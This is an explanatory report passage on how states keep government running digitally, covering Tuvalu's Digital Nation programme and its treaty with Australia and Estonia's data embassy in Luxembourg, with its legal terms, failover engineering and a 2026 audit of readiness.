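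Nobody has yet released a full model of the country that citizens can walk through, although the 2022 video seemed to promise one. Architecture critics have doubts about even a finished model. In *Tuvalu's digital twin*, Verzier (2026) calls it an "imperfect copy".

### Government services

Online services would do more than any other part of the programme to help Tuvalu function as a state, but they are also the least complete. They were originally planned in case Tuvaluans had to move abroad. Staff now emphasise their value to people living on the islands, where travel is slow. According to International IDEA, a boat from Funafuti takes five to eight hours to reach the central and southern islands and about twelve to reach the northern ones. Someone who has to collect a marriage certificate in person may lose several days.

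In February 2026, Pedro and Marinaccio gave boat tickets between islands, passport renewals and marriage certificates as examples of what online services could offer, but did not report that any of these was running. In July 2026, Mortreux and Aselu quoted a resident who still hoped the project would create digital travel documents for the outer islands. The digital identity system that would let people log in was at the exploratory stage in December 2023 and in development two years later. The Internet Society's undated country profile reports a score of 40.43 out of 100 for Tuvalu on the UN's measure of readiness for digital government.

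To process an online passport renewal, a system has to confirm who the applicant is, check the citizenship record, take a payment and send the case to an officer who can approve it. Several offices hold the information, and the project team told Global Voices that a surprisingly large number of departments were already digitising on their own. Tuvalu's eight island communities also have a good deal of self-government. Each has a *Falekaupule*, an assembly that governs by local custom, and because the customs differ, a central system that ignored them would be incomplete and probably unpopular.

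To run such services from another country, the government would need usable backups and laws that let officials work from there. The team has not reported testing such a move. As of mid-2026, a Tuvaluan government that had to leave suddenly could take its survey data and some digital stories, but there is no public evidence that it could reopen its passport office online.

### Cable, staff and money

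Until recently, Tuvalu's internet connection alone would have ruled out most of this. The country relied on satellites, which heavy rain can interrupt, and at one point the whole main government building shared 73 megabits per second, roughly what a single household in a rich country might have. Kofe and his colleagues put the national total at 340 megabits per second before 2020. A contract with the satellite company Kacific raised it to 640 in June 2020, when Tuvalu was in lockdown and schools needed to teach remotely. In 2025, a shared ground station for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, added as much as 3,000, about nine times the level before the pandemic.

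The Tuvalu Vaka submarine cable went live on 24 October 2025, and its capacity can grow to more than 10,000 megabits per second. Australia, the United States, Taiwan, New Zealand and Japan paid for it, and it connects to a larger Google cable system in the Pacific. Tuvalu now depends less on the weather and more on a few foreign operators. According to the Internet Society, Starlink has 70% of the internet market and the state telecoms company has 28%, and the diversity of Tuvalu's outside connections is poor. Cable and satellite can back each other up. If a ship's anchor cut the cable, Starlink could carry essential traffic, provided that the government had arranged this beforehand and SpaceX kept the service on.

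Servers also need power around the clock. The ministry that runs the Digital Nation is responsible for energy too, and has signed a memorandum on renewable energy with Australia, described in *Tuvalu*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT).

Skilled people may be harder to find than bandwidth. Tuvalu has about 12,000 inhabitants, and its government, like any other, needs database administrators and security specialists. UNDP's coastal project paid for seven students to study climate change, coastal engineering and environmental sciences, but the digital project also needs computing graduates. The visa scheme under the Falepili Union treaty lets up to 280 Tuvaluans a year, more than 2% of the population, move to Australia. A programmer who leaves might keep working for the government from Brisbane, but Australian employers will usually be able to pay more.

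Tuvalu relies on foreign aid for a substantial share of its public spending, according to The Cove, an Australian army website. Australia planned A$86.7 million in aid for 2024–25, up from A$17.1 million the year before, partly for the cable and coastal works. Tuvalu also has a trust fund worth hundreds of millions of Australian dollars.

Tuvalu also earns money from .tv, its two-letter country ending for web addresses, which video and streaming companies like to use. The American company Verisign managed .tv for 20 years and in later years paid Tuvalu $5 million a year. GoDaddy took over under a contract signed on 30 March 2022 (Murphy, 2022, *GoDaddy formally signs .tv registry contract*). The terms are secret, but The World (2022) cites experts who thought Tuvalu might make up to $10 million a year, which would still be only a fraction of Australia's aid.

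Like the fishing revenue, the .tv income does not depend on anyone living in Tuvalu, but Tuvalu must stay on the international list of country codes to keep it. Yugoslavia's domain, .yu, was shut down in 2010 after the country had broken up. If other governments stopped treating Tuvalu as a state, it might lose income that could fund its digital administration.

### Australia's say over a digital state

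The treaty that promises Tuvalu continued recognition also gives Australia a say over much of what a digital state depends on. Under Article 4(4), in DFAT's *Treaty text Falepili Union*, Tuvalu "shall mutually agree with Australia" any arrangement with another state or entity on security and defence-related matters. These matters include cyber security, telecommunications and energy infrastructure, and the list is open-ended. The word "entity" is broad enough to cover a company. Tuvalu gets no say over Australia's security agreements, as The Strategist's *The Falepili Union and the question of Pacific sovereignty* points out.

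In May 2024, three months before the treaty took effect, the two governments softened this with a joint interpretation, DFAT's *Explanatory memorandum*. Under the memorandum, Tuvalu may open talks with others without permission and work freely with members of the Pacific Islands Forum. Other partners can still support it on health, trade and climate adaptation. The governments expect problems only in a narrow set of cases. The memorandum is not legally binding, but both governments have promised to apply the treaty in line with it.

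To keep a copy of its population register in Taiwan, which helped pay for the cable, Tuvalu would need Australia's agreement if the plan counted as cyber security or critical infrastructure, but not if it counted as climate adaptation. Tuvalu would ask the Australian High Commissioner whether Australia thought the article applied. If the two countries still disagreed, a joint committee would discuss the matter, because the treaty does not allow disputes to go to any court. A copy in New Zealand, a Forum member, should cause no difficulty.

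Article 3(2) also requires Tuvalu to make its immigration, passport, citizenship and border controls "compatible with and accessible to Australia". Australia wants this access to confirm that visa applicants really are Tuvaluan, and it must help Tuvalu meet the standard. As a result, Tuvalu cannot design its most important identity records entirely for itself.

In return, Australia must help Tuvalu, if asked, to respond to a major natural disaster, an international health emergency or military aggression. The list does not include cyberattacks, so Australia has no clear duty under the article to help if somebody attacks Tuvalu's servers, although it can object to a foreign company that Tuvalu wants to hire to protect them.

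Either country can suspend its obligations during a dispute or leave the treaty on twelve months' notice. If Tuvalu left, it would lose the visas and the only treaty in which another country has bound itself to recognise Tuvalu after its land is gone. These terms do not make Tuvalu less of a state in law, and Australia may never refuse it anything. But a Tuvaluan government that moved its servers and ministers to Australia would depend on that one country for its premises, its aid and permission to take its data elsewhere.

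### Hope or resignation

In Tuvalu, the sharpest objection has been to the message the programme sends. Enele Sopoaga, then leader of the opposition, said in May 2023 that a digital copy "implies that Tuvalu will disappear" and that there was no reason to believe it would. Maina Talia, then a climate campaigner, worried that other countries would conclude they could let the islands drown because Tuvaluans could always go to Australia or New Zealand. Rothe and colleagues quote both men. Talia entered parliament in January 2024 and became climate minister, so he and Kofe have since served in the same government.

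Mortreux warned in 2023 that portraying Tuvalu as about to disappear may push foreign leaders to cut emissions, but may also persuade donors that money for a new water tank or sea wall would be wasted. She cited a study in which rainwater tanks had been hard to fund because donors saw Tuvalu as doomed. She argued that this was a poor reason to refuse, because people will probably be able to live there for decades and infrastructure seldom lasts more than 20 years.

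The study shows that donors can react this way, but not that the Digital Nation caused them to. Large projects, including the cable, have gone ahead since the launch. Mortreux and Aselu report that the coastal project reclaimed 16 hectares in its first two phases. According to UNDP's *Tuvalu and Partners Deliver Landmark Coastal Adaptation Project Creating New Land*, engineers designed the new ground to stay above projected sea levels beyond 2100. These donors do not seem to have given up on the islands. Private investors may have been more easily put off, though nobody appears to have measured this.

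Pedro and Marinaccio answered the critics in February 2026. They described the Digital Nation as "a story of staying in Tuvalu — not leaving it", and Pedro, who is Tuvaluan, added that he does not want to migrate. They are defending their employer's project, and their 30 or so interviews were part of its publicity work, so the interviews are weak evidence of opinion across the country. But the services they describe would be more useful to someone on Nanumea next year than to an exile in 2090. They also concede that early official messaging emphasised Tuvalu's eventual disappearance.

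Mortreux and Aselu, who do not work for the project, largely support them. They think the government is trying to tell its own story, and they blame the world's media for most of the "sinking nation" coverage, though they add that the government has at times contributed to it. They also cite research in which despairing stories about Tuvalu's future had affected the mental health of people there more than the rising sea had.

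The campaign's website supports the criticism. Visitors to Tuvalu.tv still read that at current rates the whole country will be under water "in a matter of decades". UNDP projects that, without action, high tides could cover up to half of Funafuti by 2050, which is serious but would leave much of the land dry for most of the day. The website also gives the digital plans far more prominence than the sea walls. At the same conference in 2022, Tuvalu had presented Te Lafiga o Tuvalu, a long-term plan to raise and extend its islands.

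Rothe and colleagues instead read the digital proposal as a way for Tuvaluans to keep the future open when everyone else had already decided what would happen to them, rather than as a policy programme or a cry for help. That was a fair reading of the 2022 video. It fits less well now that the project has staff, drones and a list of services to deliver, and people can judge it by whether those services, such as passport renewal, work.

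### Fenua

The critics' deepest objection concerns *fenua*, and it would remain even if every digital service worked. The word is often translated as "land", but International IDEA describes fenua as the physical islands together with their living persona and their ties to everything around them. Each island community has its own relationship with its fenua, and members of parliament know that they ultimately answer to it. Rothe and colleagues, one of whom is Tuvaluan, also describe a spiritual bond in which land and ocean speak to the people, who look after them in return, and none of the three can be separated from the others.

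On this understanding, people who lose their island lose part of themselves, even if they have a perfect record of it. Talia said that practising Tuvaluan culture in another country "is impossible." Rothe and colleagues are more hopeful, and think that a network of people, places and stories could carry some elements of fenua, especially if it stayed linked to the real ocean and whatever land remained.

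Kelesoma Saloa, a Tuvaluan who had been in New Zealand for more than ten years when The Guardian interviewed him in 2023, was enthusiastic about a digital twin as a way to stay in touch with his homeland. He can still visit Tuvalu, but his grandchildren may have only the recordings. They would learn about fishing grounds they had never seen and an island assembly that no longer had an island to look after.

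## The treaty that protects Estonia's registers in Luxembourg

Estonia and Luxembourg signed a treaty on 20 June 2017 to protect a room full of Estonian servers in Luxembourg. The room became the first data embassy, meaning computing space in another country that holds a state's data and systems under immunity from the host's authorities. The treaty does not mention statehood, unlike Tuvalu's treaty with Australia, which commits Australia to go on recognising Tuvalu as a state but does not cover any servers.

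### Why Estonia wanted a copy abroad

After Soviet rule, Estonia used old paper records to settle citizenship and land claims. It could not do so again. The land register now exists only in digital form. Estonia also keeps no paper copies of its statutes, and an act takes effect only once it appears online in the State Gazette, according to *Implementation of the Virtual Data Embassy Solution*, by the Estonian Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications and Microsoft. If every copy of the gazette disappeared, judges would have no official text to apply.

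By the time of that report in early 2015, Estonia had been storing backups in its embassies for about ten years. The practice therefore began before both crises that people usually give as the reason for the data embassy.

In April 2007, cyberattacks brought down 58 Estonian websites at once (Luxembourg.public.lu, *E-embassies in Luxembourg*), including those of the government, several banks and most newspapers. The attacks lasted 22 days (Cerulus and O’Regan, 2026, *L’Estonia ha un piano digitale per difendersi dalla Russia*). Estonia blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The attackers destroyed no data, so a backup in Luxembourg would not have helped anyone trying to reach their bank. But the attacks led officials to plan for something worse.

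Estonia started its data embassy initiative in 2013. Russia's annexation of Crimea the next year made the plan urgent, because Estonia now had to consider losing its territory and the buildings that held its data. A new cloud policy then called for the state to be able to run services and store data abroad. Taavi Kotka, the government's chief information officer, wrote that Estonia had to be able to function even after "the loss of our territory".

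### The trial with Microsoft

Under Kotka's plan, the government would run its own cloud at home, with live services and backups, and put further copies in its embassies or in allied countries' data centres. Less sensitive data could also go into a public cloud, which a company rents out to many customers.

In September 2014 the economy ministry, the justice ministry's register agency and the president's office began a three-month trial of the public cloud with Microsoft. They moved two services onto Microsoft's Azure platform: the president's website, which is mainly symbolic, and the State Gazette, which the legal system cannot do without. Both contain only public information, so the trial could not show whether a company should hold tax or identity records.

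Microsoft's *Groundbreaking project assesses public cloud for a more resilient Estonia* (2015) announced the results on 4 February 2015. The project had three main findings:

1. Keeping a copy in a public cloud was consistent with Estonian law, with some caveats. Critical services were an exception, and restricted data would need changes to the law.
2. Moving the two services and running them on Azure was technically feasible.
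3. The government needed to be flexible in order to benefit from new technology.

The first two are believable for two public websites. The third is more advice than a finding, and it suited a company that sells cloud services. The report also plainly described what could still go wrong. For example, if the digital identity system stayed in Estonia and failed there, services in the cloud would fail too.

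It was less clear whether a foreign court could order Microsoft to hand over Estonia's data. The researchers argued that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty on embassies, could prevent this because it protects a diplomatic mission's archives "wherever they may be". The US State Department accepts that documents can keep this protection while a contractor holds them. Estonia could also claim sovereign immunity, which shields a state's non-commercial property from other countries' courts. But the researchers found no clear precedent for applying either rule to a public cloud, and acknowledged that other countries might not respect the claim. A land register is also not obviously part of an embassy's archives.

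Laura Kask, the economy ministry's chief legal officer, said in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* (2017) that Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out. Siim Sikkut, Kotka's successor, told Talmazan that Estonia wanted full jurisdiction over its data and that no private cloud company could provide it. He had a point, because only a government can promise that its own police will not enter the room where the data is kept. Even so, Estonia is now building services on the public clouds of Microsoft (Azure) and Amazon as well as on a state platform.

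### Ten databases in a rented room

Luxembourg was a willing host. Its government had been promoting the country as a centre of digital trust since 2014, and the European Commission opened a data centre there in 2016. Kask found Luxembourg's officials easy to deal with. The Council of State, which reviews bills, had no comment on the treaty's substance but regretted that its title was in English. Parliament approved the treaty by 58 votes to 2 in November 2017 (Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023)).

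Estonia chose ten priority databases, which e-Estonia (2020), the government's promotional service, lists in a factsheet:

- the population register
- the identity documents register
- the pension insurance register
- the land register
- the land cadastre
- the business register
- the register of taxable persons
- the treasury information system
- e-File, the courts' case system
- the State Gazette

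Together, these databases hold most of the records needed to sell a house. They would also let a government abroad pay people more precisely than Kuwait's did with its flat allowances in 1990, because officials could look up what each pensioner was owed in the pension register. The list does not include health records. Cerulus and O'Regan describe the site as holding a copy of all Estonia's official documents, which is much more than ten databases, although e-Estonia notes that the government can add others.

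The first four databases, including the land and business registers, moved in June 2019, and Estonia planned to move the other six by September. Some copies may be updated in real time and others only periodically, so a disaster in Tallinn could destroy a few seconds of entries in one register and many hours in another. In November 2026 the site was still a backup, though work was under way to run services from it.

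Luxembourg provides the room, and Estonia owns the servers and software licences in it. According to the OECD page, Estonia's Centre of Registers and Information Systems is responsible for building and operating the system, and the country's Information System Authority is responsible for security. In 2019 Estonia was paying Luxembourg €200,000 to €300,000 a year for hosting. That fee is low enough for a government in exile to afford, though Estonia also had to buy its own equipment.

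GovInsider's *Estonia sets up “data embassy” in Luxembourg* reported that the servers' location was to "remain secret", and Talmazan could not get it from officials. But Luxembourg's promotional website names the company that runs the data centre, so Estonia is relying more on guards, locks and the treaty than on secrecy.

### What Luxembourg promised

The treaty has ten articles. Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés, printed them with the government's explanatory statement in *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy…“* (2017).

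Article 3 makes the premises inviolable. Luxembourg's police, judges, soldiers and civil servants may not enter without the approval of Estonia's authorised representative, and nobody may search the premises or seize them to pay a debt. In a fire or another dangerous emergency that needs immediate action, Luxembourg may presume that Estonia approves. The Vienna Convention has no such exception for embassies, but the 1963 convention on consulates has a similar one, so in this respect the servers have the protection of a consulate. Luxembourg's officials would decide on the spot whether there was an emergency, and Estonia could object only afterwards. Even in an emergency, firefighters may not copy the registers, because the article that protects the data has no emergency exception.

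Under Article 4, Luxembourg must take appropriate measures against intrusion and damage. Its government told parliament that the building would meet NATO standards for physical security. Measures are appropriate if they match the protection that Luxembourg gives itself, so Estonia is entitled to equal treatment but has no guarantee that the measures will work. If a national blackout shut down Luxembourg's own data centres, Estonia probably could not complain that its servers went down too.

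Article 5 protects the equipment and licences from "every form of legal process". A building firm that won a court case against Estonia, for example, could not seize the servers. Estonia has reason to want this in writing, given what Britain did with the Baltic gold in London. But immunity in Luxembourg's courts does not oblige a foreign software company to renew a licence.

Article 6 removes the main legal doubt left by the Microsoft trial, at least in Luxembourg. Everything Estonia stores in the room counts as its state archives, so the protection of a land register doesn't depend on whether it belongs to an embassy. The archives are inviolable, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict communications with the site. If a disaster interrupts those communications, the site gets the same priority as a diplomatic mission.

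Estonia may also use any encryption it likes in its official communications and send data by diplomatic courier. If Estonia encrypted the stored copies and kept the keys elsewhere, Luxembourg could break the treaty and switch off the servers, but it could not read the data. According to e-Estonia's *Data embassy*, the site uses KSI Blockchain, a system that records time-stamped digital fingerprints of data. An altered entry would no longer match its fingerprint, so the system reveals tampering, but it cannot keep data secret or restore deleted data.

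International and EU law govern the treaty, supplemented by Luxembourg's own law where applicable. If the two countries cannot settle a dispute by negotiation, it goes to three arbitrators under Article 8. Each country appoints one within two months of the request, and those two choose a president who is a citizen of neither country. If the panel is still incomplete after three months, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the missing appointments. The panel's ruling is final. Three months is a long time in an emergency, however, so arbitration would be more useful for deciding whether an entry had been lawful than for stopping one. Tuvalu has no such recourse under its treaty with Australia.

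Either country can end the treaty on 24 months' notice without giving a reason. In peacetime, two years should be enough to find another room and copy ten databases. A government that had just lost its territory would find this much harder, and would have to hope that its host did not come under pressure to end the treaty.

### Two claimants to the same servers

Suppose an invader occupies Estonia and installs a cabinet in Tallinn, while the elected ministers escape to Stockholm. Each cabinet sends Luxembourg a diplomatic note naming its own authorised representative, and both representatives ask to enter the server room.

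Article 10(4) covers the case where Luxembourg cannot identify Estonia's authorised representative, but it applies only after the treaty has ended. In that case, Luxembourg must protect the data and machines as it protects its own archives, and hand them only to "a legal representative of the Republic of Estonia". While the treaty is in force, Estonia names its representative through diplomatic channels, and the text does not provide for a case where two rival representatives are named.

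Luxembourg could lock everyone out, since its own officials already need approval to enter. This would leave the data intact and keep out the occupier's representative, but it would also stop the exiled government from replacing a failed disk. Luxembourg might also be breaking Article 2, which requires it to give the authorised representative access.

Luxembourg would eventually have to decide which of two rival cabinets was Estonia's government. The treaty contains no test for this and does not define "legal representative". The decision should be easy in a clear case of conquest, because Luxembourg is Estonia's ally in the EU and NATO, and states are not supposed to recognise annexation by force. But Luxembourg's foreign ministry would still have to make it, and the United States and Sweden made opposite decisions about the Baltic states after 1940. Arbitration would not easily settle the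 question, because both cabinets would claim the right to appoint Estonia's arbitrator.

Choosing between two groups of exiles would be harder. Estonia elects its parliament for four years, so if the ministers in Stockholm split into two factions in the sixth year of an occupation, each could say that the other's mandate had expired. The rule against conquest would not favour either faction.

The occupier might also try to end the treaty. If Luxembourg accepted the occupier's notice of termination as coming from Estonia, the immunities would lapse two years later and Article 10(4) would apply. Luxembourg would then have to protect the registers as well as it protects its own archives, but Article 10(4) does not repeat the treaty's ban on searching them. Estonia could argue that general rules of state immunity still forbade a search, though this is untested, and it signed the treaty to avoid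 relying on such arguments.

An invader could also corrupt the copies in Luxembourg within hours. They receive updates from Estonia, and the occupier's officials might soon control the computers that send them. The officials could transfer a thousand houses to new owners, and the changes would be copied to the backup. The treaty has no cut-off date like the one the UN set for Kuwait's population register, so Estonia needs someone outside the country who can stop the updates in time. Time-stamped digital fingerprints of the register would help prove afterwards what it contained on the last day of lawful government.

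Estonia may already have confidential procedures for this. The treaty also leaves Estonia free to give Luxembourg, in peacetime, a list of the ambassadors who would take over as its representative if Tallinn fell. Such a list could reduce the risk of rival claims.

### Why the site is not Estonian territory

The treaty contains no provision that makes the site Estonian territory or places it under Estonian jurisdiction, but Sikkut told Talmazan that under the agreement it is "our territory, our jurisdiction". ComplexDiscovery's *Data Embassies* describes the site as "Estonian sovereign diplomatic territory", and Luxembourg's promotional website calls such data centres the sovereign territory of the country that owns the data.

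The agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg is a separate treaty that borrows from the Vienna Convention. According to Luxembourg's explanatory statement, the data centre is not an embassy in legal or diplomatic terms, and the convention does not apply to the agreement, although it inspired many of the immunities. The treaty's preamble, which both countries signed, is consistent with this. It places the agreement "in the spirit of" the convention but describes the convention as insufficient for hosting data. Estonia's claim on the OECD page that the two countries agreed to "expand" the convention is therefore misleading.

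Even a real embassy stands on the host country's territory, although the host's police must stay out. Estonia's server room also stands on Luxembourg's territory, and its position is weaker because Luxembourg can give Estonia two years' notice to leave.

The treaty also gives no immunity to people. An Estonian diplomat in Luxembourg generally cannot be arrested, but an Estonian engineer who comes to repair a server can be, unless she separately has diplomatic status. If she carried the encryption keys, a demand that she unlock the archives would probably breach Article 6, but police might detain her while the two governments argued about it.

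Sikkut's claim about jurisdiction was better founded, because Estonian law still determines who may change an entry in the land register, wherever the disk is. e-Estonia describes the site more carefully than he did, as "something completely new under international law", but its claim that the site has the same rights as a physical embassy overlooks the emergency exception. Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept* reports that the diplomat and writer Jovan Kurbalija objects to the name "digital embassy" because a protected store of data does not do an embassy's work. But calling a leased server room with immunities an "embassy" is good publicity for Estonia, which, as *Critical Digital Sovereignties* observes, widely promotes itself as a land of digital firsts.

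### What other countries owe the site

Mando Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, reads the treaty more generously. In the abstract of her 2026 paper, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), she describes it as a unique kind of regime that "assigns diplomatic status to the data centre". In her view, Estonia has shown that a state can exercise digital sovereignty effectively outside its territory.

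This may still be consistent with Luxembourg's explanatory statement, because the site could have a diplomatic status that comes entirely from the bilateral treaty, without being an embassy under the Vienna Convention. The statement is also one government's explanation to its own parliament, so it would not bind an arbitrator. The label makes little difference between Estonia and Luxembourg, because the treaty's articles set out their obligations to each other. It matters more for other states, which the treaty does not bind. Rachovitsa looks for their obligations in diplomatic law, the principle of sovereignty and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

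Diplomatic law may offer little protection against spying. *The rules disconnected from territorial integrity*, a chapter on cyber-espionage, argues that the Vienna Convention protects stored archives only between the state that sends a mission and the state that receives it. On this reading, a third country must not intercept diplomatic data in transit but may spy on data stored on a computer. If that is right, Russia could hack into the servers and read the population register without breaching the convention, even if the servers had full embassy status.

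Sovereignty gives Estonia a better argument if the hackers do damage. If a state wrecked the servers, many governments would regard the harm on Luxembourg's soil as a violation of Luxembourg's sovereignty. Estonia could add that the attack interfered with its own government's work. Copying the data is harder to challenge on this ground, because states disagree about whether espionage without damage violates sovereignty.

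In wartime, an attacker must spare civilian objects, which would normally include a building full of pension and court records. A data centre loses that protection if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. An enemy might argue that the population register meets this test if Estonia used it to call up reservists, even if the same racks held the pension records. Cerulus and O'Regan report that in October 2026 Ukraine struck three data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex. Anyone who bombed the site in Luxembourg would also be attacking a member of NATO, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the legal status of the archives.

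## From stored copies to a government that can run abroad

Luxembourg holds copies of most of the Estonian records needed to sell a house, but the copies alone are not enough to complete a sale. Engineers would first have to load them into working software, connect the registers to one another and direct users to the new site. Switching a service from a failed site to a working one is called failover. A public website can fail over in seconds, because everyone sees the same pages and nobody needs to log in. A land register takes far more preparation, and during an invasion somebody also needs the legal power to order the switch.

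### Reopening a land register

Suppose the data centres in Tallinn stop working at 17:00 on a Tuesday, and a small team in Luxembourg has to reopen the land register from the last copy, made at 02:00. The register loses fifteen hours of data, including almost everything officials entered that day. The amount of recent data a failure destroys is called the recovery point. An extra copy at noon would have cut the loss to five hours.

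The recovery time is how long a service stays down. If a land register goes down at 17:00 on Tuesday and reopens at 09:00 on Thursday, its recovery time is 40 hours. A land register can probably close for a few days without much harm, but a single lost entry could mean that someone who has paid for a house is no longer listed as its owner. A public warning system has little data to lose but must be working again within minutes.

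To use the copy, the team needs a compatible version of the software that reads it and a valid licence. Even the right software may fail if its developers wrote it for one particular server room, because it may keep trying to connect to machines in Tallinn that it can no longer reach.

The team also needs the encryption keys. If the only set was in a safe in Tallinn, the team cannot read the copy. A spare set abroad would let them read it, but a thief who finds that set can read everything too. One compromise is to split a key among five officials so that any three can rebuild it, as long as three of them are sure to be outside the country. A running register also needs its key constantly available, because it has to decrypt entries to answer queries. Estonia can store a copy in Luxembourg that the host cannot read, but it is much harder to run a service there without exposing the data to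 the host.

Next, an official tries to log in, and the system has to check that her digital identity is still valid. If the computers that do this are all in Tallinn, she can't get in, even though the register is working. Estonia and Microsoft had already found this weakness in their 2015 trial. The team could turn the check off to save time, but then a stolen identity card would work too.

The public also has to be able to find the new site. People reach a service by its name, which might end in .ee, and the internet's directory translates that name into the numerical address of a server. Engineers can change the entry, but many devices store the old address for minutes or hours and keep trying to reach the old server. An invader who took control of the .ee directory could send people to a fake land register. Browsers could even mark the fake site's connection as secure, because the companies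 that issue website certificates generally give them to whoever controls the name. A government can reduce this risk by keeping control of the directory abroad, or by publicising a second address before it needs one.

All of this takes people who have practised it. The engineer who knows how to restore the register may be in the occupied city, and people who write instructions tend to leave out what seems obvious to them. The register also needs officials who can decide whether to accept an entry. In Estonia these are staff of the Tartu County Court, so engineers who reopened the land register still could not lawfully transfer a house.

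### Registers that depend on each other

Estonia's registers mostly do not keep copies of each other's data. To check who may sign for a company, the land register queries the business register through X-Road (X-tee in Estonian), the country's system for exchanging data between organisations. According to Sirp's *Eesti digitiigri areng 2003–2025* (2026), X-Road connects almost 1,000 databases and supports about 3,600 online services.

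Organisations on X-Road exchange data directly, without a central store. Each runs a gateway that signs and encrypts its requests and sends them to the other organisation's gateway. The gateways rely on a central service for a current list of members and trusted certificate authorities. By default, this list expires after ten minutes, and gateways without a fresh one stop exchanging data. The team in Luxembourg would therefore need this central service, and working gateways for the other registers, before it could process an ordinary sale.

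The gateways also keep logs of the messages they handle. If a bank's or notary's gateway survived, its logs might help officials reconstruct some of the fifteen hours of lost entries.

Each additional dependency makes a service less reliable. Suppose a house sale needs five systems that fail independently, and each works 99% of the time. All five would be working only 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, of the time. House sales would be unavailable for about 18 days a year, even though each system would be down for less than four. For house sales to be available 99% of the time, each system would have to work about 99.8% of the time.

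Real systems often fail together. If all five share a power supply, their outages will overlap and total downtime may be less than 18 days, but a single power cut can stop everything. Adding a second site helps only if it does not share the first site's weaknesses. If two independent sites each work 99% of the time, at least one will be working 99.99% of the time, leaving less than an hour of downtime a year. But if both sites rely on one identity check in Tallinn that works 99% of the time, the service can't do better than 99%.

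Estonia's National Audit Office, the Riigikontroll, examined a related weakness by asking what would happen to emergency help, public warnings, interbank payments and state treasury payments if data connections failed. People could generally still use these essential services, but with serious delays and inconvenience, according to *Functioning of critical services in the event of a data outage*. For example, ambulances could still reach patients when the emergency number was down. Agencies had held exercises but had not always fixed the faults they found, according to the full report, *Riigi teenuste toimimine andmeside katkemise korral* (2026). These problems arose at home, with staff at their desks and the government in control, so a move abroad would probably go worse.

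### Two live copies, and one bad entry

Engineers commonly let a site accept changes only while it is in contact with a majority of all the sites, counting itself, so that two disconnected sites cannot record conflicting sales of the same house. With two sites, neither has a majority once the connection breaks, so both must stop accepting changes unless somebody has chosen one in advance to continue. If there are three sites and one is cut off, the other two carry on and the isolated one stops.

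This works well for a fire but less well for an invasion. If two of the three sites are in Estonia, an invader who captures both has the majority, and the lawful government cannot make entries through the site in Luxembourg. If two are abroad, a peacetime break in Estonia's outside connections leaves people in Estonia unable to make entries, because the Tallinn site lacks a majority and they cannot reach the other two. No automatic rule handles both cases, because the computers can detect a lost connection but not who controls a site. A person has to decide which side should continue, then revoke the other side's credentials so that it cannot reconnect and overwrite the register.

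A live copy also does not protect against bad data. If a faulty program starts assigning houses to the wrong owners at 14:00, the other sites will copy its mistakes within seconds, just as they would copy false entries made by an occupier. To undo the errors, staff need an older stored copy and a log of later changes. They can restore the 02:00 copy, replay the log up to 13:59 and check the remaining entries by hand. But if they notice the fault after three weeks and keep copies for only two, they will have no clean copy left.

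### Three ways to prepare

A government can store copies of its data abroad, keep a standby site ready to take over, or run a service at several sites all the time. The delays below are rough estimates because they depend on the system and on how often staff practise.

| | Stored copies | Standby site | Several live sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Storage and a small room | A second set of machines, mostly idle, and regular tests | Machines and support for every site, all the time |
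| Recent entries lost | Usually hours | Seconds or minutes | Almost none, if sites confirm each entry together |
| Time to reopen | Days or weeks | Minutes or hours | Seconds |
| Exposure abroad | Encrypted files, with keys elsewhere | Readable data once the site starts | Readable data at every site, all the time |

Confirming every entry at two sites slows the service slightly. Luxembourg is about 1,600 kilometres from Tallinn, and a signal in optical fibre needs at least 16 milliseconds to get there and back. Nobody buying a house would notice that delay, so cost and the risk to the data are better reasons than distance to avoid live sites for registers. Each new site adds administrators whose accounts a hacker could steal, and using a commercial cloud may also let the provider's home government obtain the data.

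The right choice differs between registers. The State Gazette is public, so Estonia could run it in several countries with little risk, as long as nobody could alter the text. Estonia's population register is far more sensitive, and a standby site may be enough. Identity checks and X-Road's central service should probably go live abroad first, because so much else stops without them. Every register still needs older stored copies in case of bad data.

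### Thirteen systems out of 122

By June 2026, only 13 of Estonia's 122 critical information systems could operate from outside the country. Auditor General Janar Holm told parliament this on 12 November, according to *Estonia’s Digital Safety Net Slips* (Teige, 2026). The count comes from a letter his office sent to the minister of justice and digital affairs on 31 August (Riigikontroll, *Märgukiri auditi „Riigiasutuste infotehnoloogia majutusteenused“ tulemuste kohta*, 2026). Since March, the auditors had been examining how the government hosts its computer systems, and they found so many problems that they ended the audit with this letter.

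The government set a deadline of the first quarter of 2027 for making its critical databases and systems operable abroad. That deadline has not yet passed, but the auditors judged that the government could not meet it. It had prepared 13 systems in total and would have had to prepare the other 109 in about nine months, or about 12 a month.

Most of the obstacles were ordinary. The auditors examined ten ministries' areas, and in three of them nobody knew how much hosting abroad would cost. Between 18 and 20 systems needed further development before they could run in a cloud, and too few IT staff had the right skills. Officials in two areas had not decided which systems to host abroad. The audit did not cover the defence ministry.

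The auditors also found no common method for deciding which systems were "critical", so ministries and their agencies understood the word differently. The list of 122 may therefore include systems that do not belong on it and omit some that do. Moving a minor system abroad wastes money and needlessly exposes personal data, while leaving out a system that five others depend on could stop all five.

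The figure of 13 is just as hard to interpret. The owners of the listed systems had not set requirements for running them abroad, such as how quickly a system must start or how often staff must test it, so a system counted as operable might take ten minutes or ten days to restart. The letter also doesn't name the 13 systems, and a house sale would need several particular systems to be among them. Estonia might therefore be able to run far fewer than 13 public services from abroad.

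Officials also had no criteria for choosing between the data embassy, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon Web Services. Agencies still made relatively little use of the state's own cloud, set up in 2017. Some of the state's IT centres told the auditors they compared costs before choosing, but none could produce a written calculation. The ministry had no central analysis of the main threats either, such as a long power cut or the failure of a commercial cloud region. Without one, it is hard to tell which systems need a live site and which need only a stored copy.

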